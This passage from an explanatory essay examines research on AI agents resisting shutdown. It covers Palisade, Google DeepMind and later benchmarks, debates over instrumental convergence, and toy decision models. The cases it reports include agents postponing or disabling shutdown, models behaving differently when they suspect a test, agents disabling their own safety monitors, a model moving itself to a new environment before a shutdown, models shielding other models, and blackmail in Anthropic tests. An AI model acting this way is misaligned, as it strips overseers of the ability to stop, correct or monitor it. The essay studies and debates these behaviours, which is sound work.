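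Doubt about who sent the request explains only some of the non-compliance. On SWE-chat, 60.8 per cent of the non-compliant responses, or a little under 1 per cent of all responses, came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some of these were probably mistakes in choosing an option, because in 18.5 per cent of all non-compliant SWE-chat responses the model agreed to stop but chose the option for postponing. In others, the model put the task first, which was the stated reason in 12 per cent of non-compliant responses on SWE-bench, 22 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 25.8 per cent on SWE-chat. In one case, Kimi K3 confirmed the request and then postponed the shutdown because it had finished a fix but not submitted it.

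In all three collections, agents resisted least often when a message told them that the requesting team had cancelled the task, which left them nothing to finish. The amount of work already done had no consistent effect. Resistance rose towards the end of the recordings on SWE-bench, peaked around the middle on Terminal-Bench and stayed roughly level on SWE-chat.

*ShutdownMod* measures only how a model responds after it receives a request, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to make one would get a perfect score. The researchers blocked any commands the models proposed, and the models had no chance to prevent a request beforehand.

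### Signs that models suspected a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use. In Google DeepMind's experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro considered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. It did so in 33 per cent of the non-compliant runs without a warning and 89 per cent of those with one. It may therefore have resisted shutdown in some runs because it was trying to solve what it took to be the real challenge.

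Suspecting a test can also make a model behave better. Salib reports that the models in Anthropic's 2025 tests misbehaved less when they suspected the scenario was fake. When Migliarini and colleagues added "This is an evaluation" to their prompt, the self-preservation rate of Qwen3-30B's reasoning version fell from 33.2 to 19.7 per cent. But that model's baseline rate varied by about 15 points between runs, so this drop could be chance. The rate for the version without extended reasoning hardly changed.

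Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues designed their tasks to resemble ordinary work and found only 11 runs out of 1,680 in which a model clearly wrote that it might be in a test. The model did not take the shortcut in ten of these runs. But models may have had suspicions that they did not write down.

Biyani and colleagues asked two other models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from a test. The average estimate was 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench, but 0.79 for SWE-chat, close to the 0.81 the same judges gave to transcripts from real use. This makes SWE-chat the most realistic of the three, although it does not show whether the tested models identified their tasks as tests.

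Incidents in real use avoid this problem, but outsiders usually know only what the company discloses. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its agents had weakened their own safety monitoring during routine coding work. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) identifies them as GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the company had no satisfying explanation.

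Another OpenAI disclosure that month did involve a shutdown. According to *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, an internal model working as a research assistant read in a chat that a system update would shut it down. It considered arranging its own restart but dropped the idea. It left handover notes, warned the researcher about the interruption and asked for a missing access key, which it then used to move itself to the new environment. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said the behavior was not yet misalignment, but a model that prepares for shutdown could make other incidents worse.

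## How do supporters and skeptics read the results?

People who think the tests confirm the coffee argument mostly repeat its reasoning. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, responded to Palisade's October 2025 results by calling survival "an important instrumental step for many different goals", according to TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn* (2025). Landymore quotes Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, as saying that people can "nitpick" about the experimental setup until the end of time. Miotti thinks that as models get better at a wide range of tasks, they also get better at achieving things in ways their developers don't intend.

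The evidence for Miotti's trend is mixed. The three most capable models in Palisade's larger study, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs when they had not been told to allow it, according to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. But GPT-5 never resisted once the prompt asked it to comply, and several newer models almost always stopped in the 2026 tests when they could verify the request.

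Chin (2026), an engineering professor at Newcastle University in Singapore, argues more fully in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* that the results confirm Russell's argument. Chin says that Anthropic, Palisade and Apollo Research reached similar results with different setups, and that a goal, a threat to it and the means to respond are enough to explain them without a survival instinct. If so, engineers should change the goals, tools and supervision they give an agent, and need not look for such an instinct. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports a similar warning from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that AI may derive harmful subgoals from the goals people give it, though Hinton was speaking about AI in general.

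The three labs' results are less independent than Chin suggests, because all three deliberately set up a conflict between a model's goal and human control. Chin concedes that the researchers removed acceptable ways out or nudged the models towards the behaviour. The tests show that a goal can lead to resistance, but not how often this happens in ordinary work.

### Were the models just confused?

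Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who ran Google DeepMind's version of the test, think ambiguous instructions explain the behaviour in that environment. They call it a sign of accident risk, where neither the user nor the model intends harm, rather than of a model pursuing its own agenda.

In the comments under the post, one of the researchers compared the test to an escape room. A player spots the key to the next door, and a voice announces that taking it will end the game early. Many players would assume the real puzzle was how to take the key without ending the game. Gemini often reasoned this way, perhaps because the maths problems were so easy and the shutdown warning so dramatic.

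Palisade has some evidence against this explanation. One of its researchers wrote that harder maths problems, which should have made the task look less like a trick, had almost no effect on resistance. The researcher also wrote that resistance increased when Palisade moved its instructions from the user's message to the developer's prompt. This is hard to explain by ambiguity alone, because developers' instructions are supposed to carry more authority.

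The placement of the instruction may also explain why reported figures for Grok 4 differ so much. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Palisade's strictest wording cut Grok 4's resistance to 2 per cent, whereas ScienceAlert's 97 per cent figure was for instructions in the system prompt.

Another commenter on the Google DeepMind post objected that obeying a clear order does not show that a model saw no reason to resist. It may have recognised that staying on would help with the task, but given the order more weight. The toy MDP shows why the test cannot tell these cases apart. Suppose a clear order works like a safeguard term, with a penalty L for disobeying. As before, p is the chance of shutdown, V the value of the task and c the cost of interfering. The agent resists when

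pV > c + L.

In these tests p is close to 1, because the model has been told that its next request will trigger the shutdown. An agent with V = 1 and c = 0.01 has the same reason to resist whether L is 0.5 or 2, but it resists in the first case and complies in the second. Perfect compliance therefore shows only that pV was no greater than c + L. The clarified prompt may also have lowered V, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda say it amounted to telling Gemini not to worry about the maths.

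The commenter also doubted that developers could deal with every such behaviour by adding instructions, since an order to allow shutdown would not stop a model from, for example, reporting its user to the government. Russell made the same objection to LeCun's safeguard terms in 2019.

### Narrow and general instrumental convergence

One of the Google DeepMind researchers answered by distinguishing two kinds of instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a model resists shutdown because it would stop the model from doing the task it was just given. In the general kind, training has made the model tend to preserve itself whenever it has the choice, even if instructions can override this. The researcher thought that the narrow kind and ordinary instruction-following explained all the results, and that the tests therefore added no real evidence for the general kind.

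The commenter did not accept the distinction, arguing that staying on is a convergent goal because it helps with many different tasks. In the commenter's view, a model that works out that staying on helps with one task is already reasoning in the way that worries people. It would only have to notice that the same logic applies to other tasks to behave this way more widely.

The commenter's use of the term is closer to Bostrom's. Russell's coffee robot is an example of narrow convergence. General convergence, as the researcher defines it, is closer to a survival drive, which Russell's argument does not depend on.

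But the distinction affects how easily people can control a model. If a model takes its goals from its prompt, the researcher argued, developers can include a rule that overrides those goals, such as never doing anything its creators would disapprove of if fully informed. The researcher was more afraid of models with long-term goals of their own, which such a rule might not restrain. The commenter replied that a model could get a new goal in every session and still work out each time that staying on and gaining power would help, and expected this reasoning to grow stronger as companies train models on longer tasks.

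Someone else in the thread asked whether a general instruction to obey the user's intent would have stopped the resistance. A defender of the Google DeepMind reading said no, because the model doesn't know what the user intends and sometimes concludes that the real test is to disable the shutdown script. The researcher's proposal has the same problem, because a rule based on what people would approve of works only if the model correctly judges what they want.

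### A push to finish the task

Palisade and Google DeepMind disagree less than their publications suggest. After speaking to Nanda, a Palisade researcher wrote in another comment that they both thought the resistance came substantially from something like a "task-completion drive", not from an overall wish to survive. The researcher added that Palisade had never claimed otherwise. Palisade names incomplete tasks as the cause in the title of its paper, so evidence against a survival drive does not contradict its explanation.

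Palisade suspects that training is responsible. According to Chin, reinforcement learning on maths and coding rewards a model mainly for a correct final answer, so the model may learn to get around obstacles, including some of its instructions.

This is close to what Russell argued, since his robot has no survival drive either. But Russell's robot compares the value of the coffee, V, with the cost of interfering, whereas a model with a task-completion drive may have a habit of getting past obstacles. The robot should therefore resist shutdown more as V rises, while the model's habit might be equally strong for trivial and important tasks.

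So far, models seem to respond to whether resistance is useful, but not clearly to how much is at stake. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that the usefulness of resistance affected models' behavior but calling the task critical did not. In Biyani and colleagues' tests, cancelling the task had a clearer effect than the amount of work already done. Habit explains these results at least as well as calculation does. However, calling a task critical may not make a model value it more, so the results are only weak evidence against calculation.

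Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also warn that a model's action alone does not show why the model took it. A model might take a useful shortcut because its instructions were unclear or because it has learned to associate the situation with that action. The Palisade researcher acknowledged a related problem: someone who searches long enough can find a prompt that produces almost any behaviour. Palisade says it found shutdown resistance on about its second attempt, which makes it less likely that the result came from such a search.

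### What the argument still needs

Even if the task explanation is right, it may have little bearing on catastrophic risk. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad asks whether people could shut down a machine whose actions would otherwise cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. He expects few skeptics to deny that some current models resist shutdown, or that some future ones will without substantial intervention. But he doubts that such resistance supports the claim that machines would resist shutdown even when doing so would lead to catastrophe.

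Thorstad thinks the argument from instrumental convergence needs two more assumptions, one of which concerns the machine's other goals. Staying on may help a robot deliver coffee, but the robot may also have the goal of respecting people's wishes. Whether it resists shutdown then depends on how it weighs the two goals, which instrumental convergence alone does not determine. LeCun relied on designers to add such goals as safeguards, but Thorstad's point holds wherever the goals come from.

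The other assumption needed to predict resistance, Thorstad argues, is that the machine places no value on human welfare or that its other goals can outweigh a catastrophe. Human extinction would badly set back many final goals, so a machine with such goals would have a strong reason to stop. Russell's robot fits this assumption by definition, but real systems may not.

Thorstad gives four reasons for finding the empirical case too thin:

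- Palisade's task involved no significant harm, let alone a catastrophe.
- It was a single study of a single task.
- Most of the trouble came from Grok 4.
- Google DeepMind eliminated resistance in three models with clearer instructions.

The first reason is the strongest, because a model that resists shutdown to finish a maths quiz might behave quite differently if it believed that lives were at stake. The second is weaker now that other researchers have tested shutdown in different settings, although they mostly found low rates of resistance. Thorstad also overstates what Google DeepMind found. He treats the statement that a model would be wiped and replaced as a reason for the request, and suggests that giving reasons helps. But Rajamanoharan and Nanda included that statement as a threat, and compliance had already reached 100 per cent without it.

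Thorstad makes a similar criticism of the formal arguments. Elliott Thornley, another philosopher, proved that under six assumptions, an agent that expects to do better by staying on will reliably try to prevent its off button from being pressed. Thorstad answers with the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when he asks. Similarly, a machine that would rather stay on might still prefer to stop when someone asks, because it learns from the request that carrying on may be harmful, and it may also care about doing what people want.

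This is close to Russell's remedy, in which the robot learns from the human's decision to press the switch. Russell thinks designers have to build machines that respond this way, whereas Thorstad thinks pessimists have to show that machines would otherwise be so confused about human wishes, or care so little about them, that they would ignore an urgent warning.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar offer another formal argument. They assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that would have performed optimally in training. Most of these reward functions then favor staying on in a new situation where doing so leaves many more options than shutting down. Thorstad replies that learning does not work like this. Someone who has learned not to steal will not steal an unattended albino snake just because they have never seen one. Language models also apply what they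 learn to new cases, although Thorstad admits they do so imperfectly.

He cares about the diagnosis partly because the remedies can make machines less useful. Carissa Cullen and colleagues, for example, train agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. In one of Thorstad's examples, pressing a button extends a game from two steps to five and lets the agent collect more coins. An agent trained this way presses the button only about half the time, no matter how many coins it could gain. Developers might accept that loss to avoid a catastrophe, but not to fix a problem that clearer instructions would solve.

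### Do models copy us?

Models might also resist shutdown because they learned to do so from human writing. Researchers at the University of California found that models protected other models from shutdown, and suggested that they might be following patterns in human data, since people protect loved ones and even strangers (Fortune, 2026). The researchers also suggested that the models might have a general aversion to harming other agents. The coffee argument does not easily explain why a model would protect another model, unless the other model is useful for the task.

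Models in Palisade's tests resisted more often when told "you will never run again", Landymore reports, which is difficult to explain by the task alone. A temporary shutdown disrupts a single maths task as much as a permanent one, so a machine pursuing only the task would treat them alike. Palisade speculated that the dramatic wording led the models to treat the situation as fictional. But the models also resisted when it was clear that only their computer environment would be turned off, which fits the task explanation better.

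A commenter on the Google DeepMind post pointed out that in Anthropic's 2025 tests, most models still resorted to blackmail when they had no assigned goal and their replacement would share their goals. Anthropic could not tell how much of this behavior came from a desire for self-preservation, from bad reasoning or from suspicion of the scenario.

Russell now takes the imitation explanation seriously. Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* (2026) reports that he told a summit in New Delhi in November that AI systems are picking up this instinct by learning from humans. He added that it would give AI systems a reason to act pre-emptively against people if those systems faced a general threat.

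This is a different mechanism from the coffee argument, in which nobody has to build in a wish to survive. An instinct learned from human writing would be built in, if only by accident. Suppose the agent in the toy MDP places a value s on staying on, apart from any task. It then resists when

p(V + s) > c + L.

With p = 0.1, c = 0.01, no penalty and s = 0.2, the agent disables the switch even if the coffee is worth nothing, because p × s is 0.02, which is more than c. Both mechanisms can operate at once, since V and s add together. Evidence that models have copied a survival instinct therefore neither refutes nor supports the coffee argument. To isolate s, researchers have to test models with no unfinished task. Even then, full compliance shows only that s was too small to outweigh c + L.

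A copied instinct would also weaken Russell's remedy. Suppose the robot in the earlier off-switch game, with its 0.6 chance of having a good plan, also gains s from staying on. Acting at once is then worth 0.2 + s, while deferring to a rational human is worth 0.6(1 + s). The robot defers only if s is less than 1, which is the harm a bad plan would do. If s is larger, it won't defer, however unsure it is about what the human wants.

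The imitation explanation does give Russell a better answer to LeCun and Zador's point that AI systems never evolved a survival instinct, because models could acquire one from the human writing they are trained on.

LeCun does not appear to have commented publicly on the shutdown tests. Anthropic's later work gives some support to his 2019 view that developers can correct mistakes. Chin reports that Anthropic cut the blackmail rate in its test from 65 to 19 per cent by training Claude on safety principles and stories about well-behaved AI, and that newer Claude models score at or near zero on the original test. The stories may have helped by giving the model better examples to copy, but the safety principles could equally explain the improvement.

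Chin is not reassured, because Anthropic later found four other kinds of bad behaviour, including tampering with code and helping a user commit fraud. Chin thinks the same underlying motive will keep appearing in new forms. That may be true of some cases, but a model that helps someone commit fraud is not obviously protecting a goal of its own.
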